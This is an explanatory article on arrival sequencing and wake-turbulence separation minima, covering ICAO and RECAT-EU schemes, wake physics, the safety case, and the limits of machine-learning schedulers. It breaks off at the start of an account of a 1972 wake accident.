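# Aircraft landing sequences and wake-turbulence separation: why safe scheduling is hard to automate with learning methods

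## How arriving aircraft are ordered and spaced

Aircraft landing scheduling is the task of choosing the order in which arriving aircraft land, called the landing sequence, and giving each one a landing time. A runway takes one landing aircraft at a time, and every aircraft leaves wake turbulence behind it, a pair of rotating air masses (vortices) that form while its wings produce lift. A small aircraft that flies into the vortices of a large one can roll violently. Air traffic rules therefore set separation minima, the smallest distances or times allowed between two aircraft. The minimum depends on which aircraft leads and which follows, so the landing sequence partly determines how many aircraft can land on a runway in an hour.

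Controllers do this work today with the help of conventional software, and researchers have begun to train machine-learning systems to do parts of it. The hard part is showing that such a system will keep every pair of aircraft far enough apart, even on days unlike those in its training data.

### From the edge of the terminal area to the runway

A flight to a busy European airport comes within range of the arrival manager, a program that proposes a landing sequence, about 150 to 200 nautical miles (NM) from touchdown. A nautical mile is 1.852 km, and all miles below are nautical. Hasevoets and Conroy (2010) set out the steps in *Arrival Manager Implementation Guidelines and Lessons Learned*, written for Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic control across Europe.

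The program first predicts when the flight would reach the runway if there were no other traffic, using the flight plan, the radar track, the wind, a performance model for that aircraft type, and any speed limits on the route, such as 250 knots below about 10,000 feet. It then places the flight in the queue and gives it a scheduled time. Controllers see the difference between the two times as "time to lose" or "time to gain". A flight that could land at 14:05 but is scheduled for 14:09 has four minutes to lose.

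The program can change a flight's place in the queue until the flight enters what Hasevoets and Conroy call a stable horizon. Each airport chooses the distance at which this happens. Some fix the order early, and others let the program keep adjusting it until quite late.

A supervisor manages the scheduling program, sets the landing rate, blocks out runway closures, swaps aircraft, and reserves places for flights that take off within the program's range. The controller of each sector (a block of airspace) decides whether to delay a flight by the required four minutes by slowing it, lengthening its path or putting it in a holding pattern. That controller also remains responsible for keeping aircraft apart, because the program does not check its own advice for conflicts. For example, it may schedule a fast aircraft to land before a slower one that is in front of it, and the controller must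 then arrange the overtaking safely.

Controllers vary a good deal in how much weight they give the program. Hasevoets and Conroy found that some units accepted fewer arrivals when it was out of service, while at others it ran in the background and nobody really used it. European policy has since pushed for wider use. The eATM Portal, which publishes Europe's plan for modernising air traffic management, lists a requirement that arrival managers send their sequence times to en-route controllers up to 180–200 miles from the airport. The airports it names include Heathrow, Gatwick and Paris-Charles de Gaulle.

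As a flight nears the airport, approach control takes over. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the approach radar controller responsible for separating arrivals, unless the tower separates them by eye or a local agreement provides otherwise. Under the FAA's *Chapter 5. Radar*, a final controller then maintains the gap between aircraft on the same final approach, the last straight stretch to the runway.

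The tower controls the runway itself, following a rule from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets common standards for air traffic. ICAO's *Annex 11 and PANS-ATM Amendments* (2020) states that a landing aircraft may not normally cross the runway threshold until the aircraft that landed before it is clear of the runway. If the runway is still occupied, the following aircraft makes a go-around, meaning it abandons the landing, climbs away and rejoins the queue.

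Pilots usually have no say in the gap to the aircraft ahead, except on a visual approach. Once a pilot reports the aircraft ahead in sight, and the controller instructs the pilot to follow it and keep clear of it, ICAO no longer requires the controller to apply wake separation. *Mitigation of Wake Turbulence Hazard*, an aviation safety reference article, explains that the pilot in command then becomes responsible for acceptable spacing behind a heavier aircraft. For all other flights under instrument rules, FAA's *Chapter 2. General Control* requires controllers to maintain minimum wake separation until touchdown.

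Recorded traffic from clear days can include gaps that pilots judged by eye, some of them smaller than the separation minima. A model trained on these records will learn the wrong spacing rules if it cannot tell those landings from the rest.

### Three limits on the gap

Three separate requirements limit how closely one landing can follow another, and the largest of them sets the gap.

Radar separation guards against collision, and the minimum distance depends on how precisely the surveillance system shows where aircraft are. ICAO's general minimum is 5 miles. According to *Separation Standards*, an authority may reduce this to 3 miles where the equipment is good enough, and to 2.5 miles between aircraft on the same final approach within 10 miles of the threshold. The eATM Portal lists an objective, *Minimum pair separations based on RSP*, for a non-wake minimum as low as 2 miles on final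 approach.

Wake separation gives the leading aircraft's vortices time to sink, drift away or weaken before the following aircraft arrives. It is required only for some pairs of aircraft. El Khoury notes in *ICAO Wake Turbulence Groups* that controllers don't need to take special measures where the ordinary minimum is larger than the wake minimum.

Runway occupancy is the time the leading aircraft spends on the runway before it turns off. Thompson (1997), at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, treated it as a separate requirement alongside the radar and wake rules, and EUROCONTROL's *RWY Throughput Enhancement Solutions* still does the same.

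The limit that governs spacing depends on the aircraft and on how quickly the leader clears the runway. At 140 knots over the ground, an aircraft covers 2.5 miles in 64 seconds. If the leader clears the runway in 50 seconds, the radar limit governs, with 14 seconds to spare. If the leader misses its exit and needs 75 seconds, runway occupancy governs, and a follower at 2.5 miles will arrive before the runway is clear. When an airliner follows a much heavier one, the wake minimum of 5 miles, or 129 seconds, exceeds both of the other limits.

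FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* allows 2.5 miles on final approach only where records show an average runway occupancy of 50 seconds or less, and only if controllers still apply the wake minima. The average is a fairly weak guarantee, since half the aircraft may take longer. The rule works because people handle the slow cases, and the same paragraph requires that the tower can see the turnoff points. Cutting the radar limit to 2 miles would shrink the time between arrivals from 64 seconds to 51, so a slow exit from the runway would matter for almost every pair with no wake minimum.

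### Weight categories and the ICAO minima

ICAO groups aircraft types into wake categories and sets wake minima by category. Since November 2020 there have been four categories, defined mainly by certificated maximum take-off mass. Heavy covers types of 136,000 kg or more, Medium covers types below 136,000 kg and above 7,000 kg, and Light covers types of 7,000 kg or less. Super has no mass threshold and consists of the types that ICAO lists as Super in its register of aircraft types, including the Airbus A380.

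ICAO sets these minima for arrivals. The distances apply where controllers have surveillance such as radar, and the times are the older alternative.

| Leader | Follower | Distance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super | Heavy | 5 NM | 2 min |
| Super | Medium | 7 NM | 3 min |
| Super | Light | 8 NM | 4 min |
| Heavy | Heavy | 4 NM | none listed |
| Heavy | Medium | 5 NM | 2 min |
| Heavy | Light | 6 NM | 3 min |
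| Medium | Light | 5 NM | 3 min |

According to ICAO's *Introduction to RECAT*, any other pair, such as a Heavy behind a Medium, has no wake minimum, so the radar minimum applies. The wake distances apply when both aircraft use the same runway, or parallel runways less than 760 m apart. They also apply when the follower flies directly behind the leader, or crosses behind it, at the same altitude or less than 300 m below.

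The separation required in the table depends on which aircraft lands first. A Medium behind a Heavy needs 5 miles, while a Heavy behind a Medium may need only 2.5, so swapping the two can halve or double the gap. A scheduler saves time by choosing an order with smaller gaps.

The categories are also coarse. The heaviest Medium can weigh about nineteen times as much as the lightest, but the table has no wake minimum between two Mediums. ICAO's 2020 amendment lets national authorities approve an alternative with seven groups, A to G, based on wingspan as well as mass. Behind a group B aircraft such as a Boeing 777, an Airbus A320 then needs 4 miles instead of 5, while a small regional jet, the CRJ100, still needs 5.

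Some required gaps are larger under the new groups. By El Khoury's comparison, a Challenger 300 business jet behind an A320 needs 1.5 miles more than before, because both were Medium under the old scheme and only the radar minimum applied. The FAA uses its own scheme of nine categories. ICAO and others derived these distances from wake measurements and safety arguments. A scheduler takes them as inputs, which differ by country and sometimes by airport.

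### From miles to seconds

Landing schedules use times, but most separation minima are given as distances. A follower that must be *d* nautical miles behind when the leader crosses the threshold will land 3600 × *d* / *v* seconds later, where *v* is the follower's average ground speed in knots.

At 140 knots in calm air, an aircraft covers 5 nautical miles in about 129 seconds. A 30-knot headwind cuts its ground speed to 110 knots, and the same distance takes about 164 seconds. If every pair of arrivals needed 5 miles of separation, the runway could handle 28 landings an hour on the calm day and 22 on the windy day. The rate falls because the separation rule fixes the distance, and each aircraft takes longer to fly it into a headwind.

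Where the ICAO table gives both a distance and a time minimum for a pair of aircraft, dividing the distance by the time gives an implied speed. Seven miles in 3 minutes is 140 knots, and 8 miles in 4 minutes is 120. For all six pairs with both minima, the implied speed is between 100 and 150 knots, which is roughly how fast such aircraft approach in still air. In a strong headwind the two minima no longer match. A Medium behind a Heavy still needs 2 minutes under the time minimum, but needs 164 seconds to fly the minimum distance. Time-based separation holds the time constant and lets the distance shrink. The eATM Portal describes it as a way to maintain runway capacity whatever the headwind, with the radar and runway limits still in force. Heathrow has put it into operation.

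Scheduling research often needs a fixed table of minimum separation times in seconds. The simulation model in *A Hybrid Tabu Scatter Search Algorithm for Simulation-Based Optimization* (2025) derives one from the FAA's separation distances by assuming a 5-mile final approach at a constant nominal speed. That is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but a schedule can satisfy every entry in the table and still break the distance rule in real wind. An algorithm that spaces aircraft at exactly the tabulated minimum is most at risk of this because it leaves no margin.

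### Compression and buffers

Aircraft slow down on final approach, and the leader slows first. For a short while the follower is flying faster than the aircraft ahead, so the gap between them shrinks. Controllers call this compression.

Suppose two aircraft fly at 160 knots, separated by the required minimum of 5 miles, and each slows to 130 knots when it is 4 miles from the threshold. The leader takes 111 seconds to fly those last 4 miles, and the follower covers 4.9 miles in that time. When the leader crosses the threshold, the gap is therefore only about 4.1 miles, almost a mile below the minimum.

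To end with 5 miles, the controller has to start with 5.9. The extra 0.9 is a buffer, spacing added to the minimum to absorb compression, wind and prediction errors. If a headwind takes 30 knots off both ground speeds, the two aircraft fly at 130 and 100 knots. The leader then spends longer on the slow stretch, and the buffer has to grow to 1.2 miles.

Controllers cannot know these speeds exactly in advance, because pilots slow down at different points and the wind near the ground may differ from the wind higher up. Controllers therefore leave more space than the average case needs, and at 140 knots each extra mile uses about 26 seconds of runway time. According to the eATM Portal, a support tool would have to account for the true airspeeds of the leader and follower and the wind along the glide slope, and better anticipation of compression should let controllers reduce the buffer and land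 more aircraft. This is the commercial case for better prediction, but a smaller buffer is safe only if the prediction is good.

### Who goes first

Each aircraft has a time window, the span between the earliest and latest times at which it can land. A scheduler can usually delay a flight by much more than it can bring it forward. An aircraft 150 nautical miles out that averages 300 knots will land in 30 minutes, and flying 5 percent faster would save it less than a minute and a half. It could lose much more time by slowing down or circling, as long as it had enough fuel.

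Within these windows, the usual starting point is first come, first served. Hasevoets and Conroy describe this as the general principle for arrival managers, and list equity between flights, spreading delay and grouping by wake category as alternatives. The order is based on predicted landing times, so a fast jet can count as first while it is still behind a slower aircraft. If a prediction is wrong, the resulting order may not be first come, first served.

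The FAA tells controllers to serve aircraft in order of arrival "as circumstances permit", but lists exceptions. An aircraft in distress has right of way over all other traffic. Air ambulances, search and rescue flights and the presidential aircraft get priority, and so do diverted flights when controllers can manage it. *First Come, First Served*, an article in the pilots' magazine FLYING, adds everyday reasons for departing from that order: aircraft type and speed, route, weather, and traffic flow restrictions.

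Controllers also change the landing order to increase runway capacity. In *Arrival Management for Systemised Airspace*, an Oxford project with NATS, the British air traffic control company, Yang notes that aircraft queuing for Heathrow do not necessarily land in the order they arrived, because blocks of similar-sized aircraft need shorter gaps.

Controllers have to carry out each change to the landing order by radio, and a change may disrupt gate plans that airport staff have already based on the published landing times. Kristian Pjaaten, who led the arrival manager project at the Norwegian provider Avinor, wanted a tool that was strict and stable when traffic builds up and flexible at other times. A program that switched to a slightly better order every thirty seconds would not be stable enough for heavy traffic.

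### Choosing the schedule and predicting a quantity

Machine learning can be used in this process in two ways. A learned scheduler, trained on data or by trial and error, chooses the landing order or the landing times. A learned predictor only estimates a quantity, such as the following aircraft's flying time over the last few miles, and a fixed rule turns that estimate into a spacing.

Yang's project, for example, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulation and gets rewards for good outcomes. The program observes the number and positions of the aircraft and chooses speed instructions, which in effect determine when each aircraft lands. It earns a reward when an aircraft lands without breaking the minimum separation. The aim was to recommend actions to controllers and keep aircraft from waiting in holding stacks.

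Controllers treat the minimum separation as a limit, but in the program it only affects the reward, so training makes violations rarer without ruling them out. Yang found that a version with a neural network improved faster than two classical methods, which became too slow as the model grew more precise. The neural network version lacked the classical methods' guarantee of finding the best strategy, but that guarantee covered only the strategy's quality in a simplified simulation and would not have shown whether the real gaps were safe.

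EUROCONTROL describes a method that sets spacing from local records of how long each aircraft type stays on each runway. It estimates that the method could increase landings by up to 5 to 10 percent, depending on the traffic mix. A trained model would be well suited to predicting this spacing, and could do so without changing the rule that applies the largest of the runway occupancy, radar and wake limits.

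A predictor's errors are easier to measure than a scheduler's. If a model underestimates the spacing a pair needs by 5 seconds, the follower at 140 knots ends up about 0.2 miles too close. An analyst can measure that error on thousands of past landings and add a buffer that covers most of it. A scheduler's mistake may not be a timing error that a buffer can cover. It may put a Light behind a Super in a gap meant for two Mediums, and past landings provide no correct answer for comparison because the controllers that day chose a different order.

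Prediction and scheduling are not fully separate, because an arrival manager sorts flights by predicted landing time and a biased prediction can reorder the queue without anyone deciding to. They still require different evidence. For prediction, the evidence must cover the size and frequency of errors, especially the rare large ones. Scheduling requires evidence about every order and time the system might choose, or a separate check that catches bad choices before a controller acts on them.

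## Wake measurements and the safety argument for the minima

Any test of a learned predictor or scheduler compares gaps with the separation minima, so it depends on those minima being right. According to *"RECAT-EU" European Wake Turbulence Categorisation and Separation Minima on Approach and Departure* (Rooseleer, 2024), ICAO's weight-based wake rules date back more than 40 years. Since then, European researchers have measured wakes at several large airports and used the results to justify smaller and more specific distances, comparing each new distance with an old one that pilots have flown for years.

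### How a wake forms and weakens

A wing produces lift because the air below it is at higher pressure than the air above. Air flows around each wingtip towards the low-pressure side, and the disturbed air behind the wing soon rolls up into two vortices. They turn in opposite directions, so the air between them moves down and the air outside them moves up.

The strength of a vortex is its circulation, written Γ: the speed of the air around a circle centred on the vortex, multiplied by the circle's circumference. To stay up, an aircraft has to push air down at a steady rate, and the vortex pair carries that downward momentum. This balance gives the initial strength, which Vechtel, Holzäpfel and Rotshteyn (2022), in *Assessment of Aircraft Separation Reduction Potential for Arrivals Facilitated by Plate Lines*, write as

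Γ₀ = *m g* / (*ρ b*₀ *V*)

Here *m* is the aircraft mass, *g* is gravity (9.81 m/s²), *ρ* is the air density, *V* is the airspeed and *b*₀ is the distance between the two vortices. If the wing spreads its lift in the ideal way, *b*₀ is π/4, or about 79 percent, of the wingspan.

The Airbus A310 is a Heavy with a wingspan of 43.9 m. If it approaches at 120 tonnes and 140 knots (72 m/s) in sea-level air with a density of 1.225 kg/m³, its vortices are 34.5 m apart and their initial circulation is 120,000 × 9.81 / (1.225 × 34.5 × 72), or about 387 m²/s. The air 10 m from the centre of one vortex moves at about 6 m/s. An aircraft that flies into the middle of that vortex meets rising air on one wing and sinking air on the other, which makes it roll.

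Each vortex also pushes the other down, so the pair sinks at Γ₀ / (2π*b*₀), which for this A310 is 1.8 m/s, or about 350 feet a minute. The wake's time scale, *t*₀, is the time the pair takes to sink a distance equal to the spacing between the vortices, *b*₀, and here it is 19 seconds. Researchers measure a wake's age in multiples of *t*₀ because the wakes of very different aircraft then weaken along much the same curve.

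The time scale *t*₀ is 2π*ρVb*₀³ / (*m g*), so it grows with the cube of the vortex spacing *b*₀. An aircraft with 10 percent more wingspan, at the same weight and speed, leaves a wake that starts 9 percent weaker but has a time scale 33 percent longer. Weight classes don't account for this difference. The A310, the A300 and the MD-11 are all heavy for their wingspan, so their wakes start strong and decay quickly.

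A wake's circulation falls slowly at first, as the vortices spread by diffusion, and then quickly, as they break up. Vechtel and colleagues fit each measured wake with two exponential curves, a slow one up to a time *t*d and a faster one after it. Turbulence in the surrounding air makes the rapid decay start earlier.

A wake's position matters as much as its strength. Several miles from the runway, the A310's wake could sink more than 200 m in the 129 seconds before a follower 5 miles behind arrives, and the follower would pass above it. Near the ground the vortices have no room to sink, so they spread sideways and can rebound, to about 300 feet for large aircraft (Koloschin, Vechtel and colleagues, 2025, *Improved pairwise aircraft separation minima applying Plate Lines*). Landing aircraft cross the last 900 m before the runway at well under 300 feet, so a rebounding wake can rise back to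 the next aircraft's height. Pilots report more encounters near the ground than anywhere else, and they have the least height there in which to recover.

### Measuring wakes with lasers

A lidar, or laser radar, sends out laser light, and dust and droplets in the air scatter some of it back. The frequency of the returning light shifts with the speed of those particles towards or away from the instrument. The lidar sweeps its beam up and down across the approach path to map the air's motion in a vertical slice. Software then finds the two wake vortices in the slice and estimates their position and circulation on each sweep until they fade.

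Europe's wake database draws on measurement campaigns at Frankfurt, Paris-Charles de Gaulle, Heathrow and, more recently, Dubai, according to ICAO's *Re-categorisation of Wake Vortex Separation Minima and Time-Based Separation* (2018), a paper that European states submitted to an ICAO conference. Heathrow supplied most of the evidence for landings, with more than 100,000 wake tracks in two years. Rooseleer describes this as the largest database of Heavy wakes in the world. EUROCONTROL used a six-month record from Frankfurt to extend the results to departures. It took the approach speeds of each aircraft type from two years of radar and transponder data at Heathrow and Paris.

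Before much of this, the arrival of the A380 prompted more than 180 hours of flight tests, including deliberate wake encounters at cruising height, according to *RECAT*, an article in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary.

Vechtel and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) describe how they turned raw tracks from a later campaign at Vienna into evidence. From May to November 2019, lidars scanned five vertical slices of the approach, between 310 and 910 m from the runway threshold. The researchers excluded any wake that the wind carried more than 50 m to the side within 29 seconds and did not bring back, because a following aircraft would never meet it. They counted each remaining wake's age from when it was one wingspan above the ground. They then divided every strength by Γ₀ and every age by *t*₀, which put all the aircraft types on one graph.

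DLR ran the campaign to test plate lines, rows of upright panels in front of the runway that make wakes break up sooner. The panels shortened wake lifetimes by 22 percent for Medium aircraft and by up to 37 percent for Heavies.

### The reasonable worst case

Most wakes are harmless by the time the next aircraft arrives. The separation minimum has to be large enough for the exceptions, which occur on calm days, when light wind leaves the wake near the approach path and smooth air lets it last longer.

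EUROCONTROL calls these conditions the reasonable worst case. For RECAT-EU, its first revision of the ICAO scheme, the analysts kept only the wakes that lasted longer than about five times *t*₀, which made up 2 percent of the data. They used the median of those wakes as the standard decay curve and scaled it to each type of aircraft. For wakes higher up the approach, the later pair-by-pair scheme sets the weather conditions directly, with a weakly stable atmosphere and a turbulent energy dissipation rate of 0.0004 m²/s³.

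What counts as "reasonable" depends on choices about wake strength and turbulence. Half of the selected wakes were stronger than the median, so roughly one measured wake in a hundred outlasted the curve. Air can also be calmer than the assumed turbulence value. *Reduced Wake Turbulence Separation Minima between Departures*, by De Visscher and Rooseleer, simulates take-offs with that value as low as 0.0001.

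The 2 percent also depends on the weather during the measurements, so a "2 percent" wake at one airport can be an ordinary wake in another data set. When Vechtel and colleagues applied the five-*t*₀ cutoff to the Vienna data, their curve differed from EUROCONTROL's, and they had to lower the cutoff to 3.5 *t*₀ to match it. At that cutoff, 72 percent of the Vienna wakes passed, because the team had deliberately taken measurements in calm weather.

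### How hard the wake rolls the follower

The same wake can shake an airliner and overturn a small jet, so the analysts need a measure of severity for the follower. They use the rolling moment coefficient (RMC), which is the twisting force that the wake puts on the follower's wings, scaled by the follower's size and speed. In the form that Koloschin and colleagues take from EUROCONTROL's safety case,

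RMC = Γ / (*V b*f) × *A* / (*A* + 4) × *F*

Γ is the circulation left when the follower arrives, and *V*, *b*f and *A* are the follower's airspeed, wingspan and aspect ratio (how long and narrow its wings are). *F*, a number below 1, corrects for the size of the vortex core relative to the follower's wing. The formula assumes that the follower flies straight into the centre of the vortex, so it gives an upper bound.

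Suppose the A310's wake has weakened to 194 m²/s, half its initial strength, and the follower flies at 140 knots with an aspect ratio of 8. The coefficient is 0.066 for a follower with a 20 m wingspan, like an Embraer 145 regional jet, and 0.044 for one with a 34 m wingspan, like an A320. De Visscher and Rooseleer treat an encounter as significant from 0.03.

### Accepting a new gap by comparison with an old one

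No formula turns a rolling moment into a probability of an accident, so EUROCONTROL never tried to show that a given gap is safe in absolute terms. It argued that a new gap is acceptable if the follower's worst encounter is no worse than one that airports already tolerate. For the pair-by-pair scheme, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Pick reference pairs that busy airports already handle often at the ICAO minimum. In EUROCONTROL's *RECAT-EU-PWS scheme* (2022) the leader is always the Airbus A340-600. The followers are the Embraer 145 for Medium jets, the ATR 42-500 for Medium propeller aircraft, the Cessna 510 for Lights and the A310 for Heavies.
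2. Work out how strong the A340-600's wake would still be, in worst-case air, when the follower arrives at the ICAO distance, and what rolling moment it would cause.
3. For any other pair, find the distance at which the rolling moment comes down to the same value. That distance, in half-mile steps, is the new minimum.
4. Check the whole traffic mix. For each level of severity, compare the share of landings that could suffer an encounter at least that bad under the old and new rules.

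The safety argument depends mostly on the choice of reference. EUROCONTROL chose common pairs, partly so that the most exposed followers would end up better off. It could have chosen the most exposed pair in the ICAO scheme and still have claimed that nothing got worse.

Some calculated minima were slightly worse than the reference. EUROCONTROL accepted them if the excess was no more than the reference pair would see if the two aircraft flew 0.1 miles closer together, which is about the precision of a controller's display. De Visscher and Rooseleer put that tolerance at 0.002 in the rolling moment coefficient.

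Step 4 allows the new rules to produce more low-severity encounters, as long as they don't produce more severe ones. Koloschin and colleagues report that the safety case for the pair-by-pair scheme predicts 60 percent more uncritical encounters. EUROCONTROL recommends that airports tell airlines about this and that cabin crew sit down before the aircraft joins the final approach. The safety argument therefore accepts more mild bumps in exchange for fewer severe rolls, which the statement that safety "is maintained" doesn't make clear.

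### RECAT-EU: six categories

RECAT-EU splits ICAO's Heavy and Medium categories in two each, using wingspan as well as weight. Rooseleer gives these minima in nautical miles. A dash means that only the radar minimum applies.

| Leader | Super Heavy | Upper Heavy | Lower Heavy | Upper Medium | Lower Medium | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Heavy (A380) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Upper Heavy (777, A330) | – | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
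| Lower Heavy (767, A310) | – | – | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Upper Medium (A320, 737-800) | – | – | – | – | – | 5 |
| Lower Medium (E190, ATR 72) | – | – | – | – | – | 4 |
| Light | – | – | – | – | – | 3 |

The old Heavy category included both the A340-600 and the Boeing 767-300, though their wingspans differ by more than 15 m. An A340-600 had to stay 4 miles behind a 767, but under RECAT-EU it needs only the radar minimum of 2.5 miles. Rooseleer estimates that busy airports can handle at least 5 percent more landings and take-offs at peak hours.

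A Light aircraft must stay at least 7 miles behind an Upper Heavy, while ICAO requires 6. The Light category now extends up to 15 tonnes, so it includes some aircraft that ICAO treats as Medium. Airports do not have to adopt these rules for small aircraft. Austria uses a mixed version that keeps ICAO's distances for aircraft below 7 tonnes, so at Vienna a Cessna Citation may fly 6 miles behind an A330, but at an airport with the full scheme it must stay 7 miles back.

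EUROCONTROL consulted regulators, air traffic companies and manufacturers on its safety case for nine months. It also gave the wake data to EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, so that EASA's reviewers could rerun the analysis. In October 2014 EASA confirmed in a letter that member states could use the scheme as a basis for updating their own. Paris-Charles de Gaulle adopted it in 2016 and Heathrow in 2018. Slides that EUROCONTROL presented in 2025 also list Barcelona and Amsterdam, with partial versions at Warsaw, Leipzig, Cologne and Toulouse.

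### RECAT-EU-PWS: one minimum for each pair of types

With six categories, each minimum still has to protect the weakest follower in a group against the strongest leader. The next scheme, RECAT-EU-PWS (pair-wise separation), replaces the groups for common aircraft with a minimum for every combination of 103 aircraft types, which make up more than 95 percent of traffic at major European airports. It uses 20 categories for the rest.

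| Leader | Follower | ICAO | RECAT-EU | RECAT-EU-PWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A380 | A320 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| A330-300 | A320 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 767-300 | A320 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| A330-300 | Embraer 190 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| A330-300 | Saab 340 | 5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| A330-300 | Cessna 510 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

The separation for the Saab 340, a small propeller airliner, depends on the scheme, even though the aircraft and the wake are the same. It gets 5 miles as a Medium under ICAO, 7 as a Light under RECAT-EU, and 5.5 when the separation is calculated for the individual type. A scheduler trained on one table would give it the wrong spacing under either of the others.

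Some distances in the table of 103 aircraft types are as short as 2 miles, but at that range the radar or runway limit usually sets the spacing. Controllers can't memorise thousands of distances, so the full scheme needs a separation delivery tool, software that marks on the radar display where the following aircraft should be. EUROCONTROL expects up to 10 percent more runway throughput at peak times than under the ICAO categories.

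Britain's regulator approved the reasoning first. In its *CAA Opinion* (2024), published on 18 October, the UK Civil Aviation Authority confirmed after its own review that the safety case "provides the assurance" that British air traffic providers can use RECAT-EU-PWS as a basis for updating their minima. It took the same position on RECAT-EU, for which Britain had until then relied on EASA's letter. Each provider still has to assess the change at its own airport, with its own traffic and equipment, before it can switch. EASA was reviewing the pair-by-pair case in 2022, and in early 2025 Koloschin and colleagues still expected EASA's approval "in the near future".

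### Why wind permits smaller gaps

All of these distances are based on calm air. In wind they are usually larger than necessary, for two reasons that have to be treated separately in the safety argument.

Time-based separation deals with headwind, which can cut landings at Vienna from 41 an hour to 35, according to the European paper to ICAO.

Keeping the time between aircraft constant in a headwind exposes the follower to a younger wake. Two aircraft with an airspeed of 140 knots and a gap of 5 miles are 129 seconds apart on a calm day. In a 30-knot headwind, the same 129 seconds corresponds to only 3.9 miles. Both aircraft are flying through moving air, so the follower reaches the air that the leader disturbed after 3.9 miles at 140 knots, which takes 101 seconds. The wake it could meet is therefore 28 seconds younger than on the calm day. The shorter distance is safe only if the wind has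 weakened the wake or moved it enough to make up for those 28 seconds.

Wind weakens wakes by making the air near the ground turbulent. In De Visscher and Rooseleer's model, turbulence at a given height rises with the cube of the wind speed. With their values for a grass surface, a 5-knot wind produces about half the worst-case turbulence figure at a height of 40 m, a 10-knot wind about four times the worst-case figure, and a 20-knot wind more than thirty times. The headwind also carries the wake back up the approach, by about 0.8 miles in this example, to where a normal 3-degree glide path is about 270 feet higher, so the follower passes further above the wake.

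A crosswind helps by pushing the wake off the approach path. At 10 knots, a wake travels 50 m to the side in about 10 seconds. A light crosswind, however, can be worse than none. Near the ground the two vortices move apart, each at roughly the speed it was sinking, which is about 3.5 knots for the A310. A crosswind of 3.5 knots therefore blows one vortex away at double that speed and holds the other almost still in front of the runway.

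Weather-dependent separation would reduce the minima whenever the total wind or the crosswind exceeds a set value. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2016), from Europe's air traffic research programme, the project showed such reductions to be acceptably safe in principle. The project tested them for arrivals in one real-time simulation and cancelled the departure simulation because no suitable simulator was available. The European states told ICAO in 2018 that the method would be ready from 2020.

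Each airport has to use its own records, its runway direction and the threshold it sets to work out how often the wind qualifies, so two airports with identical traffic could gain very different amounts. An arrival manager may fix the landing order half an hour before touchdown, so it needs a forecast of the wind on the final approach for when the aircraft will be landing. If the wind drops in the meantime, the aircraft will already be too close together for the calm-day rule.

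### Where the comparison is weak

The case for using the A340-600 and its followers as the reference is that aircraft have flown in those pairs at the ICAO distance often and without trouble. That record is decent evidence that the risk is low, but it does not measure how low. If the reference pairs were riskier than anyone thinks, every pair aligned with them would be riskier too, because the safety argument is relative.

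The argument also depends on which aircraft people measured. Light aircraft are the most vulnerable followers and often the rarest in the data. At Palma de Mallorca, De Visscher and Rooseleer studied whether controllers could shorten an extra minute of spacing between some take-offs. Light aircraft made up only about 0.5 percent of the traffic, too few to support a conclusion, so the researchers kept the full minute for them. A machine-learning system trained on the same records would not default to the longer spacing where data are scarce unless someone designed it to.

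Outsiders cannot fully check the European calculation, because the severity, wake and traffic data are in appendices covered by non-disclosure agreements. Vechtel and colleagues rebuilt what they could, using public estimates of speed and setting landing mass at 85 percent of the maximum. They found that the Boeing 747-8 was the worst leader, whereas EUROCONTROL had found the A340-600. They consider this difference minor for their comparison of landings with and without plate lines. But when they varied the share of 747-8s in the traffic, the frequency of the most severe encounters changed a lot. The traffic mix in the European case dates from August and September 2014, and fleets have changed since.

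The safety argument also has a gap higher up the approach. RECAT-EU's safety case concentrates on encounters close to the ground. It acknowledges that wakes at the same separation are typically stronger further out, but judges them less hazardous because the pilot has height to recover. Koloschin and colleagues checked the upper part of the approach for the pair-by-pair scheme. For a Learjet 35, a small business jet, they found that the largest rolling moment at the published minimum comes from a Boeing 737-900, not from the A380 or any other wide-body. Aircraft flying exactly at their minima therefore do not all face the same risk. Plate lines would not allow the Learjet to follow the 737 more closely, because the panels work only near the ground.

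### What ten seconds short would mean

This argument does not produce an accident rate. The severity comparison assumes that every follower at the minimum distance flies into the wake in the worst atmospheric conditions, and the formula places the aircraft at the wake's centre. Vechtel and colleagues call this the absolute worst case and expect the real risk to be far smaller. Airbus flew 200 deliberate encounters at about 35,000 feet, and the Flight Safety Foundation reported that the crews did not manage a strong one every time. Airbus also concluded that a severe encounter is possible more than 5 miles behind some aircraft. Cruising flight differs from an approach, but these results show that the severity of encounters can vary at a given distance.

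If a scheduler puts a follower ten seconds too close, the gap at 140 knots is 0.39 miles too short, about four times the 0.1 miles that EUROCONTROL tolerated. If severity grew in proportion, the rolling moment coefficient would rise by about 0.008, which is a large increase when 0.03 is significant. That number does not apply generally, since it comes from a small change to a reference pair. Ten seconds is half a time scale for the A310's wake but only about a third for that of a much larger aircraft.

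Rounding also makes it harder to judge how much a loss of spacing matters. Suppose the calculation gives 3.2 miles for one pair of aircraft and 3.5 for another, and the table lists both as 3.5. If each pair loses ten seconds of spacing, nearly eight of those seconds only use up margin that rounding added for the first pair, but all ten reduce the calculated distance for the second. On a breezy afternoon, the wake may be gone in either case.

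A scheduler that trades seconds of separation against minutes of delay needs to know how much risk each lost second adds. The minima don't show this, because each table entry is just a distance that regulators have accepted. Any estimate of how steeply the risk rises below that distance would have to start from counts of what has happened to aircraft that flew into wakes.

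## Accidents and reported wake encounters

Investigators have reconstructed a few landing accidents in enough detail to state the gap between the two aircraft in seconds. Most other evidence about what happens when aircraft fly closer together than the separation minima comes from pilots who flew into a wake, recovered, and chose to report it.

### Delta Air Lines Flight 9570

On 30 May 1972 a Delta Air Lines DC-9 was practising approaches at Greater Southwest International Airport in Fort Worth, Texas. An American Airlines DC-10, about four times as heavy, was training on the same runway. The DC-9 had three Delta pilots and an FAA inspector on board, and all four died when it rolled over and hit the runway.

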